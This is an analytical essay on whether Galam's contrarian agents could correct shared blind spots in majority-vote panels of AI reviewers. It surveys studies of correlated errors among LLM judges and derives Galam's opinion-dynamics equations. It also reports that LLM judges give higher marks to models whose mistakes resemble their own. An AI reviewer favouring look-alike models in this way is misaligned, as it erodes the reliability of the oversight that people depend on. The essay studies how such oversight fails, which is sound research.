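# Galam's contrarian agents as a remedy for shared errors in panels of AI reviewers

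## AI review panels, shared errors and contrarian agents

In an AI review panel, several AI models judge the same item, such as a piece of code, a paper or another model's answer, and a rule, usually majority vote, combines their verdicts into one. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (Li and Hai, 2026) reports that organizations increasingly use such panels to verify facts, review code and screen decisions. *The End of Code Review* (2026), which argues for handing code inspection to AI agents, recommends running several independent reviewers and requiring consensus before sign-off. If one model makes a mistake, the others are supposed to outvote it, but this fails when the models make mistakes on the same items. Since 2004 the French physicist Serge Galam has modelled groups in which some members, whom he calls contrarians, always take the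 side opposite to the majority around them. It is an open question whether a few contrarians would reduce an AI panel's shared mistakes or only add noise to its verdicts.

Suppose nine models vote on whether a change to a hospital's billing program is safe to merge. The change lets the program record an external cause, such as a fall from a ladder, as a patient's principal diagnosis. The medical coding guidelines forbid this, but the code is tidy and runs, and nothing in it indicates that the rule exists. All nine models wrongly approve the change.

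The case is invented, but Zietsman (2026), in *The Specification as Quality Gate*, tested a similar one by planting the same kind of error in a short function and giving it to four AI reviewers from three model families, five times each. None of the twenty reviews caught it. The test used only five functions, chosen because their bugs break conventions that a reader cannot infer from the code, so it doesn't show how common such misses are in ordinary work. In a larger test, Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found that nine models from seven families were all wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. The task was to judge how one sentence bears on another, not to review code. A shared blind spot is an item on which all or nearly all reviewers give the same wrong verdict.

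### Why a majority should be right, and when it is not

The argument for voting goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, who published his jury theorem in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives a modern statement of the theorem for a choice between two options, one of them correct. It assumes that each voter has the same probability of being right, that this probability is above one half, and that voters are right or wrong independently of one another. Under these assumptions, a majority of a larger (odd-sized) group is more likely to be right than a majority of a smaller one, and the probability that the majority is right approaches certainty as the group grows.

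If nine voters are each independently right 70% of the time, a majority of at least five will be right about 90% of the time. All nine will be wrong with probability 0.3 to the ninth power, or on about 2 in 100,000 items.

The nine voters can share errors and still each be right 70% of the time. If one item in ten is a blind spot on which all nine are wrong, and each is independently right about 78% of the time on the other items, the panel's accuracy drops only from 90% to 87%. But the panel is now unanimously wrong on one item in ten, and adding more voters of the same kind cannot raise its accuracy above 90%.

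Independence is the premise that has failed. One can try to restore it by considering each item separately, with everything the voters have in common held fixed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this undermines the other premise, that each voter is more likely to be right than wrong. Once the shared circumstances are fixed, the votes may well be independent, but some circumstances are misleading, and under those each voter is more likely to be wrong. A bigger panel is then more likely to reach the wrong verdict. Contrarians are appealing because, if there are only two verdicts, the one opposite to the majority's is correct on a blind spot. But a contrarian cannot tell a blind spot from the far more numerous items on which the majority is right.

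### Shared training and mutual influence

Reviewers can share a mistake without communicating. A secret ballot stops one vote from affecting another, but it does not make the votes statistically independent, because common causes still act on all of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists shared evidence, concepts and methods among these causes. For language models, the obvious candidates are overlapping training data and similar training methods. In the billing case, every model lacks the same coding rule before the review begins. Zietsman adds that a reviewer with no written specification can check the code only against itself, so the reviewer and the model that wrote the code may make the same mistake. In the model Li and Hai use, a shared component of judgment keeps the error rate above zero however large the panel becomes.

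Discussion can also lead to shared errors. The Yale psychologist Irving Janis used the term groupthink for what happens when the desire for harmony leads a group to agree without critically evaluating the alternatives. The outward part of this is conformity, a shift of one's answer toward that of the group, which can be studied in language models without attributing a desire for harmony to them. Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026), in *Who Convinced Whom?*, ran three copies of the same small model on each question, either in debate or in the same number of rounds of solitary reflection. In tests of three different models, debate raised the rate of unanimous wrong answers by 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points over reflection. Copies of one model share nearly everything to begin with, so the comparison with reflection is needed to isolate the effect of reading one another's answers.

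The two sources of shared error call for different remedies. A designer can keep reviewers from influencing each other by collecting their verdicts before they see anyone else's. That would not help with the billing change, because each of the nine models would approve it alone. Catching that error requires knowledge the panel's members lack, which could come from a reviewer trained on the coding rule or a test that encodes it. Zietsman's tests of this kind caught all five planted errors in his set, though he had written them with those errors in mind. A panel with varied knowledge can still miss an error if the one informed member gives way during discussion.

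The case for contrarians is stronger, at least in theory, against errors that spread through discussion than against errors that every reviewer started with. A contrarian needs a majority to oppose, so in a panel that votes once and in isolation, it cannot act until the votes are counted, and then it can only flip its own. In a discussion it might do more, such as prompting the others to state their reasons or helping a wavering reviewer hold out, but it still would not supply the missing coding rule.

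### Five kinds of dissenting agent

People use "contrarian" loosely for anyone who disagrees, which hides differences that matter for a panel. These differences show up in the earlier billing example if eight reviewers approve the change and the ninth is a different agent each time.

In a panel of nine AI reviewers, a contrarian rejects a faulty code change because the other eight approve it. If they had noticed the fault and rejected the change, the contrarian would have approved it. Galam's original paper, *Contrarian Deterministic Effect*, defines a contrarian as someone who deliberately opposes the prevailing choice of others "whatever this choice is". The contrarian first votes with its current opinion and switches only after a majority has formed. *Chaotic, staggered and polarized dynamics in opinion forming*, by Borghesi and Galam, has no permanent contrarians and instead gives every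 agent some probability of acting as one on each occasion. Galam's *Contrarian Majority Dynamics* (2026) allows both versions and notes that they lead to the same equation for the group as a whole. The difference would matter in a panel of nine, because a permanent contrarian's final vote is predictable once the other eight have a majority, and so adds no information about the code beyond their votes.

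A stubborn agent that has settled on "reject" keeps rejecting whatever the other reviewers decide. If eight other reviewers favour "approve", a contrarian also rejects, so the two are hard to tell apart. If the eight then switch to "reject", the stubborn agent stays where it is and joins the majority, while the contrarian switches to "approve". In *Ratio-Dependent Contrarian Activation in Opinion Dynamics*, Galam (2026) treats the two as separate departures from the conformist, who adopts the local majority's side, and dates his introduction of stubborn agents to 1997, seven years before the contrarians. It is easy to build a stubborn agent by accident when a contrarian is intended. *12 Angry AI Agents* (2026) restages the jury of the film *12 Angry Men* with language models. It reports that 17 of 18 runs ended in a hung jury and attributes this to a form of stubbornness, in which agents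 anchored on the position they first received.

The devil's advocate is assigned to argue that the hospital should not merge the change. It may think the change is fine, and it may vote to approve it afterward. The assignment governs what it says, whereas Galam's rule governs which side an agent ends up on. A devil's advocate also has to give reasons, and it could happen to find the coding rule while looking for them, whereas a contrarian that only follows Galam's rule need not look at the code at all.

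A genuine dissenter rejects the change because its training covered the rule about external causes, and it would do so whether or not the other eight approved. Zietsman reports a real instance, in which a bug planted in a function for aircraft fuel reserves swapped the figures for jet and piston aircraft. Gemini caught the swap in all five of its runs and the other three reviewers missed it in all of theirs, so a majority vote would have overruled the only informed reviewer. A designer can protect such a reviewer but cannot create one by instruction. *Minority Sentinel* (2026), for example, instructs one of three debating agents not to change its answer unless it finds a genuine logical error in its own reasoning. On the billing change, that instruction would help an agent that knew the rule, but would make an agent that didn't know it more stubborn.

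Finally, a refuting reviewer is told to look for evidence that the change is wrong, such as a patient record that the new code would mishandle. It rejects the change if it finds such evidence and approves it if an honest search finds none. Unlike the contrarian, it bases its verdict on the code, and unlike the genuine dissenter, it starts without a view of its own. It can still miss an error, since a reviewer that has no information about the coding rule may check a hundred records and find nothing wrong.

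### What Galam built contrarians for

Galam, born in 1952, trained as a physicist in Paris and Tel Aviv. He spent much of his career at the French national research centre CNRS and later joined Sciences Po, a social sciences university. He is one of the pioneers of sociophysics, which applies the methods of statistical physics to social behaviour. Statistical physics explains the bulk properties of matter by the interactions of many simple particles, and sociophysicists treat voters or consumers similarly. Starnini, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Opinion dynamics*, count a 1982 paper by Galam and others among the works that opened the field. Shirzadi, Cruciani and Zehmakan (2025), in *Opinion Dynamics*, credit him with the first sociophysical models in which people repeatedly meet in small groups and adopt their group's majority view.

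In that model, without contrarians, repeated discussion in groups of three leads the whole population to adopt whichever opinion started ahead. Galam added contrarians to explain why some real elections end almost level, such as the American presidential election of 2000 and the German parliamentary election of 2002. In groups of three, once more than about one in six people are contrarians, support drifts toward an exact tie whatever the starting point, and chance decides the winner. He concluded that the two results had been inevitable and that more like them would follow. The paper gives no estimate of how many American or German voters actually behaved as contrarians. A follow-up, *From 2000 Bush-Gore to 2006 Italian elections*, counts the German election of 2005 and the Italian one of 2006 as fulfilled predictions, and attributes the clearer result between Bush and Kerry to a Bin Laden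 videotape released days before the vote. These elections are not a severe test of the theory, because results that don't fit it can be explained away so easily.

For review panels, the purpose of Galam's model matters more than its record. Starnini and colleagues define an opinion as a subjective view, in contrast to an objectively true statement, and Galam's two opinions are interchangeable labels, neither of them correct or incorrect. His contrarians explain how a majority can fail to form, but his model cannot be used to determine whether that majority would have been right, which is the only question of interest in code review. Galam's recent insistence that contrarians "are not thermal noise" does not remove this limitation. He is making a technical point about the process, that a contrarian switches in response to the majority and not because of a random outside disturbance. He grants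 that, in the aggregate, contrarians and noise can both reduce consensus and stabilize a mixture of opinions.

Searches of preprints from 2025 onward found no study that proposes or tests Galam's rule on an AI panel, with an agent that votes and then switches against whatever majority has formed. The searches did not cover the wider web. The closest match was a prompt in *WebWeaver* (2026), a paper on how an attacker could infer which agents in a system communicate with which. Under that prompt, an agent must find a flaw in "whatever the current majority opinion is" and argue against the leading choice. Its target moves with the majority, as in Galam's model, but it is told to argue rather than switch sides, which makes it a devil's advocate. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) also suggests checking whether a devil's advocate protocol breaks up conformity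 among AI agents.

A proper test would have to measure accuracy, because disagreement is easy to produce and a poor stand-in for it. In *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026), raising the share of stubborn agents to 10% reduced how often populations of one small model reached consensus, from 90.7% to 16.7%. But the average opinion hardly changed, moving by at most 0.15 across the models tested.

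Accuracy has to be broken down by item, because a contrarian can spoil right verdicts as well as correct wrong ones. Suppose a panel's first vote is right on 900 items out of 1,000. Correcting 50 of the 100 wrong verdicts would be a remarkable success, but spoiling 50 of the 900 right ones, or one in eighteen, would cancel the gain. *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025) found that reversals of a wrong consensus were infrequent but contributed more to final accuracy than any other change of position. A useful comparison would run the same panel on the same items with a contrarian, without one, and with an agent that flips its vote at random equally often, to separate the effect of opposing the majority from that of noise. It would show whether the contrarian produces a higher share of correct final verdicts than either alternative, and whether any gain falls on the shared blind spots or only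 on items where the reviewers were already divided.

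## Measurements of how often AI reviewers make the same mistakes

A contrarian can improve a panel's verdict only on items where the majority is wrong, so its value depends on how often AI reviewers are wrong on the same items. Researchers have mostly measured this by having models judge each item without seeing one another's answers, so the shared errors they find come from what the models have in common before any discussion.

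### Nine judges, about two votes

The most direct measurement is Kohli's, from May 2026. Nine models, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, decided whether the first sentence of a pair implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The main test used 1,000 pairs from the MNLI dataset. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and Kohli counted their most common label as correct.

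Kohli scored each judge's answers 1 if wrong and 0 if right, then computed the correlation between these scores for each of the 36 pairs of judges. The mean correlation was 0.391, where 0 means that one judge's errors give no information about the other's and 1 means that the two err on exactly the same items.

The effective number of votes expresses this as a number of independent voters. The formula comes from the survey statistician Leslie Kish. For n votes whose errors have a mean correlation r:

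effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

For Kohli's panel the denominator is 1 + 8 × 0.391, or 4.13, so the effective number of votes is 9 divided by 4.13, or 2.18. This is how many independent votes would have an average with the same variance as the average of the panel's nine correlated votes. Averaging n independent votes divides their variance by n because separate errors partly cancel, but correlated errors cancel less.

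Each further judge of the same kind adds 1 to the numerator and 0.391 to the denominator, so the ratio approaches a limit of 1/0.391, or about 2.6. Five of the nine judges provide 1.96 effective votes on average, and the other four add only 0.22. The limit applies to judges whose errors overlap as much as these do. If the mean correlation fell to 0.20, nine judges would provide about 3.5 effective votes.

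Kohli repeated the test on three other datasets. In SNLI, the judges do the same task with different sentences. In AlphaNLI, they choose which of two hypotheses better explains what happened, and in RewardBench, they choose the better of two chatbot replies. To predict how independent judges would do, Kohli simulated nine judges that had the same individual error patterns as the real ones, allowing for item difficulty, but made their errors independently.

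| Dataset | Mean error correlation | Effective votes | Panel accuracy | Best single judge | Predicted if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 0.391 | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 0.354 | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 0.328 | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 0.440 | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The panel barely beat its best judge on MNLI and lost to it everywhere else. That comparison is a little unfair, because identifying the best judge requires the answer key. But on MNLI, dropping any one of six judges would have raised the panel's accuracy, which shouldn't happen if every vote adds new information. Rewording the prompt hardly changed the effective number of votes, and asking the judges to reason step by step lowered it to 1.94.

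### How many of the errors are blind spots

All nine judges got 51 MNLI items wrong. They gave the same wrong label on 29 of these and split between the two wrong labels on the other 22. The panel was unanimous on 319 items and right on 290 of them, so about one in eleven unanimous verdicts was wrong. Overturning every unanimous verdict would therefore have discarded ten correct verdicts for each wrong one.

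In most of the panel's errors, at least one judge had the right label but was outvoted. This happened on 229 of the 280 items that the majority got wrong, while no judge was right on the other 51. Some of the outvoted judges were probably right by luck, since there were only three labels to choose from.

Kohli tested three ways of weighting the judges' votes. One estimates each judge's error pattern from the votes alone, and another weights judges by their accuracy on items with known answers. Neither closed more than 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the accuracy predicted for independent judges on any dataset. The third, which gives less weight to judges with overlapping errors, closed 21% of the gap on RewardBench but did worse than a plain majority vote on AlphaNLI. No set of weights can help on the 51 items where no judge voted for the right label.

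Some of the 51 "errors" are debatable, because 36 of them come from the third of the dataset on which people disagreed most, and a model that disagrees with a narrow human majority has not clearly made a mistake. But ambiguity does not explain the overlap in general. On the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were still worth only 2.67 votes.

Kohli also estimated the effective number for people by drawing ten human labels per item. Those ten labels were equivalent to 5.8 votes on MNLI, 4.8 on SNLI and 4.0 on AlphaNLI, roughly twice the figures for the models, though I would not rely on the exact ratio.

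The correct answer was defined as the most common human label, so people as a group could not be wrong on these items. Forecasting questions avoid this problem because their answers depend on what later happens. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a mean error correlation of 0.77 among three models on 568 forecasting questions, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters in earlier research. The human figures come from different questions, but the comparison, like Kohli's, suggests that models share errors more than people do.

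### More accurate models err more alike

Kohli's panel had nine members, and a different nine might have shared fewer mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more models: 349 on one set of multiple-choice questions, 71 on another, and 20 on matching résumés to jobs. On the multiple-choice questions, they measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Among the 349 models, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% if models chose at random among the wrong answers. Among the 71, it was 60%, compared with 33% for random choice.

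Models from the same company or built on the same architecture agreed more on wrong answers. After allowing for such shared features, Kim and colleagues still found that more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found the same trend in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. They sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model only with models from other developers in its band. The mistakes were more alike in the more accurate bands.

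These studies measure different things, which matters for a panel that can only approve or reject. Kohli's correlation measures whether two judges err on the same items, but not whether they give the same wrong answer. Kim and colleagues' rate measures how often two models' answers match when both are wrong, but not how often both are wrong. With only two verdicts, this rate would always be 100%, since two wrong verdicts have to be the same. Goel and colleagues take how often two models give the same answer, weighted by the probability each assigns to it, and subtract the agreement expected from their accuracy alone, so that two good models don't look alike merely because both are usually right. Their measure is (A − C) / (1 − C), where A is the rate of agreement and C is the rate expected by chance.

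Shared errors can become rarer even as the correlation between models' errors rises. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the exact relation for two models judging false claims. If each accepts a false claim with probability p, and their errors have correlation r, they both accept it with probability p² + r × p(1 − p). Two reviewers that each accept 30% of false claims, with a correlation of 0.4, both accept 17.4% of them. Two better reviewers that each accept 10%, with a correlation of 0.6, both accept only 6.4%. The second reviewer is nevertheless less useful as a check in the better pair, because it accepts 64% of the false claims that the first one accepts, up from 58%.

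Goel and colleagues had nine models grade other models' answers. The nine gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for the accuracy of the model being graded. Adding reviewers that resemble the model that wrote the work would therefore add votes for that model's mistakes.

### Why pairwise correlation cannot count blind spots

Suppose three reviewers judge four items and each is wrong on two. In one case, the first reviewer is wrong on items 1 and 2, the second on 1 and 3, and the third on 1 and 4. In another, they are wrong on 1 and 2, 1 and 3, and 2 and 3. Every pair of reviewers shares exactly one error in both cases, so the error correlations are all zero. But the majority is wrong on only one item in the first case, where all three reviewers are wrong on item 1, and on three items in the second, where no item has all three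 wrong.

*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves that, for three or more models, pairwise correlations do not determine how often all of them are wrong. That rate has to be measured directly, and it limits the accuracy of any method that selects one of the models' answers. In a test of 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, all the models failed on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%. A statistical model fitted to all the pairwise correlations predicted 2.3%. In a smaller test, all 18 models failed on the same 5 of 63 hard programming problems.

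Whether all the models failed on the same question depended heavily on its format. Chen found no item among 130 multiple-choice science questions that every model got wrong, but when the models had to answer 79 such questions without seeing the options, all of them failed on 10. With four options and a large pool of models, at least one is likely to guess correctly. A lucky guess is even more likely when the only choices are to approve or reject, so a large review panel may seldom be unanimously wrong even when none of its models has found the fault.

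### Whether a more varied panel helps

Mixing models from different companies, the obvious remedy, made little difference in Kohli's panel. The mean correlation was about 0.44 for pairs from the same family and 0.39 for pairs from different families. The three most correlated pairs each combined models from different families, and the highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Keeping only the best judge from each family left seven judges worth 1.93 votes, less than the original nine were worth, because the best judges tended to fail on the same hard items.

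Gorbett and colleagues found a larger drop in correlation but almost no benefit. They read each model's verdict from its internal activity, using simple classifiers trained to separate true claims from false ones. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families cut the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate at which both accepted a false claim fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that rate rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. The rate for individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so which models were paired mattered far more than whether they came from different families.

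A more varied panel can also include weaker judges. Chen tried all 455 trios from a pool of 15 models and found that a majority vote was on average less accurate than the trio's best member, by 2 percentage points on an easier mix of questions and 10 on a harder set. Diversity helped only when Chen chose models of similar accuracy. Three different models then beat three answers from the single best one by an average of 2.7 points.

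*SynthAVE* (Scarinci, Negri and colleagues, 2026), a study from Amazon, provides the strongest evidence in favour of panels. It used seven models with three prompts each to check whether product descriptions supported statements such as "the colour is silver". These 21 judges had a mean error correlation of 0.36 and were equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes, similar to Kohli's nine judges. Yet the panel was more accurate than any single judge, and three models with one prompt each (91.8%) beat one model with three prompts (89.9%). An expert who checked 100 unanimous verdicts overturned none. A panel with a low effective number of votes can therefore still be useful, especially when the text usually contains the answer. However, the expert checked only verdicts that matched the label already on file, and no one inspected 86% of the labels. Finding no errors in 100 verdicts is also compatible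 with a true error rate of up to about 3%.

Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, found that language models usually shared the most confident errors of a different kind of model. In September and October, they tested two decision models, which return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text. On the 84 items where Jev, one of the decision models, was most confident in a wrong verdict, three language models gave the same wrong verdict 96% of the time. Independent errors would have produced about 50%. For the other decision model, Perplexity's Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 48%.

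Many of Jev's confident errors fell on items where the human raters had disagreed, so some of the overlap may reflect doubtful labels. Perplexity also built the Decider from a language model, so it differs less from language-model judges than it appears to. Still, taking the median verdict of several judges never significantly beat the most accurate judge.

There is less evidence from code review. *RTLReviewBench* (2026), a test on hardware designs written as code, found that a majority vote of three models from different providers only matched the best single model, at 97.4%. Across twelve models, its reviewers erred mostly in the opposite direction from the hospital billing example, rejecting correct designs 325 times and missing bugs 59 times. To be useful, a contrarian on such a panel would sometimes have to argue for approval.

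Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts. A review by the model that wrote the pieces plus a review by a different model found 56.7% of the errors, while two reviews by the original model found 42.7%. Two reviews by the strongest outside model did not do significantly worse than the mixed pair, so the gain may come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one. Song could not fully verify the records of the original model's reviews. The study counted an error as found if either reviewer reported it, so the result does not carry over to a majority vote.

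### Detecting shared errors without an answer key

All these researchers had correct answers to compare with, but a working review panel does not. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) shows that if two judges disagree about whether an answer is correct, at least one of them is wrong, but if they agree, they may both be right or both be wrong. Agreement is not strong statistical evidence of correctness either. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) found that when GPT-4.1 gave the same answer to a hard science question in at least 80% of 50 attempts, that answer was wrong 48% of the time.

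Gorbett and colleagues found a partial way around this. They gave two models each claim and its opposite, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that it is more than 72. If both models accept both claims, they must share an error, and no answer key is needed to detect it. The check misses shared errors when both models accept the false claim and reject the true one. A panel whose members all lack the same coding rule could fail this way, approving the faulty billing change and rejecting the correct version.

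## Galam's model of a population with contrarians

While most of those studies measured the errors that reviewers bring to a discussion, Galam's model describes how discussion then changes the number of agents on each side. Each agent holds opinion A or opinion B and can change it only in response to a count of the opinions in a small group. The model contains no arguments or evidence, which makes it simple enough to solve with school algebra.

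### How discussion produces unanimity

Let p be the share of the population that holds opinion A. In each round, the agents meet in random groups of three, and everyone in a group adopts its majority opinion. The whole population then mixes before the next round.

A group ends up with opinion A if it began with three supporters of A, which has probability p³, or with two, which has probability 3p²(1 − p). The 3 is there because any of the three members could be the lone supporter of B. After one round, the share holding A is therefore:

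p' = p³ + 3p²(1 − p) = 3p² − 2p³

In the example in Galam's original paper, 45% of the population supports A at the start. Support falls to 43% after one round, then to 39%, 34%, 26%, 17%, 8% and 2%, and is almost zero after the eighth. This happens without anyone giving a reason to prefer B, because supporters of A are slightly more likely to be outnumbered, and each round's losses make that more likely in the next.

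An even split is the tipping point of this process, meaning the level of support above which an opinion grows and below which it shrinks. Zero and 100% are its attractors, the levels toward which repeated discussion drives the population. Borghesi and Galam make the process easier to follow by measuring support from the tipping point. If p = ½ + s, so that s is A's lead over an even split (negative if A is behind), the equation becomes:

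s' = 1.5s − 2s³

When s is small, the last term hardly matters, and each round in groups of three multiplies the majority's lead by about 1.5.

The equation depends on the mixing between rounds, which makes the opinions in each new group independent of one another. In his July 2026 paper, Galam stresses that this makes the equation exact, not an approximation. Strictly, this requires a very large population. A panel of nine reviewers that always meets as one group has no mixing.

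### Adding contrarians

A contrarian votes in its group like everyone else, and once the group has a majority, it takes the opposite side. Let x be the contrarian share and M the share of agents whose group chose A, which is 3p² − 2p³ as before. After the round, two kinds of agents hold A: conformists whose group chose A, and contrarians whose group chose B. Their combined share is (1 − x)M + x(1 − M), which simplifies to:

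p' = (1 − 2x)(3p² − 2p³) + x

Suppose 600 of 1,000 agents support A and 10% of agents act as contrarians. Without contrarians, one round would raise A's support to 648. With them, about 65 of those 648 agents switch to B, and about 35 of the other 352 switch to A, leaving A with 618. Contrarians are equally common on both sides, so more of them leave the larger side. On balance they always help the minority, although no individual contrarian prefers either opinion.

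To find the attractors, one looks for levels of support that a round leaves unchanged. In terms of the lead, the equation is now s' = (1 − 2x)(1.5s − 2s³). Setting s' equal to s gives either s = 0, an even split, or two other solutions:

p = ½ ± ½ √[(1 − 6x) / (1 − 2x)]

With x = 0.10, the fraction under the root is 0.4/0.8, or one half. Its root is about 0.71, so the attractors are about 0.85 and 0.15. The tipping point is still one half, so the opinion that starts ahead still wins, but the contrarians limit it to about 85% of the population.

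Contrarians also slow the process down. An opinion that starts at 45% takes 17 rounds to reach its attractor at 15%, compared with 8 rounds to reach zero without contrarians. After two rounds it is still at 43% instead of 39%.

### Why the majority disappears at one in six

As x increases, the two attractors move toward each other, and at x = 1/6 they meet at one half. Above that share, the expression under the root is negative and an even split is the only attractor. A population that starts at either 95% or 5% then drifts toward 50%.

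Discussion in groups of three multiplies a small lead by 1.5. The contrarians then multiply it by (1 − 2x), because each agent who switches takes one supporter from one side and adds one to the other. The lead grows only if 1.5(1 − 2x) is greater than 1, that is, if x is below the threshold of 1/6.

The drift can be slow. At x = 0.20, a small lead shrinks by only 10% per round. A 95% majority falls to 80% after one round but is still 58% after ten. When the split is exactly even, agents keep changing sides, in equal numbers in each direction.

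If the proportion of contrarians, x, is above 1/2, each round turns the majority into a minority. These swings shrink until the population settles at an even split if x is no more than 5/6, but persist if x is higher. *Democratic Thwarting of Majority Rule in opinion dynamics* (Galam, 2025) gives the example of x = 0.90, where support ends up alternating between about 85% and 15%, though anyone is unlikely to build a review panel with so many contrarians.

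### How the threshold depends on the group

A random group of nine reflects the population's majority more reliably than a group of three, so it amplifies a small lead more, and cancelling that effect takes more contrarians. In a group of five, the majority can lead by 1, 3 or 5 votes, which can happen in 10, 5 and 1 ways respectively. The amplification factor is (10 × 1 + 5 × 3 + 1 × 5) / 16, or 1.875. The critical share x satisfies 1.875(1 − 2x) = 1, so it is 7/30, or about 0.23.

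| Group size | Growth of a small lead per round, without contrarians | Critical contrarian share |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | × 1.00 | 0 |
| 3 | × 1.50 | 0.17 |
| 4 | × 1.50 | 0.17 |
| 5 | × 1.88 | 0.23 |
| 7 | × 2.19 | 0.27 |
| 9 | × 2.46 | 0.30 |

The figures for groups of two and four assume that ties favour neither opinion. A shared prejudice about how to break ties would change the figures. Pairs do not amplify a lead, so even a tiny share of contrarians eventually produces an even split. For very large groups, the critical share approaches one half.

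The preprint of Galam's original paper gives the threshold for groups of five as 0.33, and *From 2000 Bush-Gore to 2006 Italian elections* repeats this figure, but the formula in both papers gives 0.23. The threshold rises steadily with group size, so the value for five cannot be higher than the 0.30 for nine. The preprint's general equation also has a factor of (2x − 1) that should be (1 − 2x). With the wrong sign, support would be negative in a population without contrarians. Galam's 2026 papers have the correct sign.

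The threshold also depends on the model's other rules. In *The influence of contrarians in the dynamics of opinion formation*, Gambaro and Crokidakis (2017) let agents be undecided as well as for or against, and had each agent respond to one other agent at a time. A contrarian share of about 7% was enough to prevent a lasting majority in this model, and simulations in which each agent responded to two others gave about the same figure. The threshold of one in six is therefore specific to Galam's groups of three, and should not be used as a general rule for how many dissenters a group can include and still reach a lasting majority.

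### Contrarians who oppose only unanimous groups

In the original model, a contrarian opposes a 2–1 majority as readily as a unanimous group. Galam's April 2026 paper separates the two cases. Each agent opposes a group that was unanimous from the start with probability u, and a group that was split 2–1 with probability v. The equation becomes:

p' = (1 − u)p³ + 3(1 − v)p²(1 − p) + 3v·p(1 − p)² + u(1 − p)³

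A small lead is now multiplied by 1.5(1 − u − v) in each round, so the majority persists as long as u + v is less than 1/3. If the two probabilities are equal, each must be below 1/6, as in the original model.

When opinion is almost evenly divided, unanimous and split groups count equally. Only a quarter of groups are unanimous, but they favour the leading opinion three times as strongly as split groups do.

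Agents who oppose only unanimous groups can therefore do so with a probability of up to 1/3 before the majority disappears. The attractors are:

p = ½ ± ½ √[(1 − 3u − 3v) / (1 + u − 3v)]

With u = 0.20 and v = 0, the fraction is 0.4/1.2, or one third, and the attractors are about 0.79 and 0.21. If agents opposed every majority with the same probability of 0.20, no majority would last. With u = 0 and v = 0.20, the fraction is 1 and the attractors return to 1 and 0. Agents who oppose only split groups have nothing to oppose once everyone agrees, so they cannot prevent unanimity.

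For a review panel, the version in which contrarians react to unanimity looks more promising, because a shared blind spot produces a unanimous or nearly unanimous vote. These contrarians would leave divided votes alone, but like any contrarian they could not tell a shared error from a correct verdict.

Toth and Galam (2021), in *Deviations from the Majority*, had already derived the same equation, condition and attractors. They also studied groups of five, in which the outcome can depend on the size of the initial majority. If agents oppose a 3–2 majority 80% of the time and never oppose a larger one, an opinion that starts with more than about 72% support grows to unanimity, while one that starts with 60% returns to an even split. With groups of three, or with contrarians who oppose all majorities equally, an even split and a lasting majority are never both possible outcomes for the same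 population.

*Majority versus minority dynamics*, by Mobilia and Redner, describes a related model that gives the minority a more active role. All three members of a group adopt the majority's opinion with some probability, and otherwise all three adopt the minority's. Mobilia and Redner had in mind a minority that is forceful or charismatic. The majority in the population grows only if groups follow their own majority more than two thirds of the time. In a 2–1 group, following the majority converts one agent and following the minority converts two, so the majority has to win twice as often to break even.

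For the average level of support, this is the same as Galam's 2026 model with u = 0 and v = 1/3 at the threshold. A unanimous group has no minority to follow, so it never changes. Mobilia and Redner point out that any finite population must therefore eventually become unanimous and stay that way. When minorities win often, the expected time to unanimity grows exponentially with population size, so a large population stays divided in practice. A small one could reach unanimity by chance fairly soon. Unanimity is not permanent with Galam's original contrarians, because they can break up a unanimous group at any time.

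### Permanent and occasional contrarians

A panel's designer could make one reviewer a permanent contrarian or have the reviewers take turns in the role. Physicists call fixed roles "quenched" and roles drawn afresh each time "annealed". Starnini and colleagues classify Galam's original model as annealed, which corresponds to the rotating role.

In July 2026, Galam claimed that occasional and permanent contrarians lead to the same equation, because an agent picked at random acts as a contrarian with probability x in either case. But more than twenty years earlier, Stauffer and Sá Martins had found a large difference between the two in *Simulation of Galam's contrarian opinions on percolative lattices*. They simulated 10,000 agents who met in random groups of three, with 45% on one side at the start, and averaged the results over 100 runs of 500,000 updates each. With occasional contrarians,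 the majority disappeared at a contrarian share of 0.17, as Galam's equation predicts. With permanent contrarians, it survived up to a share of about 0.39.

Galam overlooks the opinions that agents carry from one round to the next. Mixing the population makes the composition of each group random, but a permanent contrarian still brings the opinion it took in its last group, which is more often the minority opinion. An agent's opinion is therefore correlated with its role, contrary to the assumption behind the equation.

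One can estimate the effect by looking for a small lead that stays constant from round to round:

- Among permanent conformists, the lead is twice as large as in the whole population. They never take a turn as contrarians, so they bring the majority's opinion with them to the next meeting.
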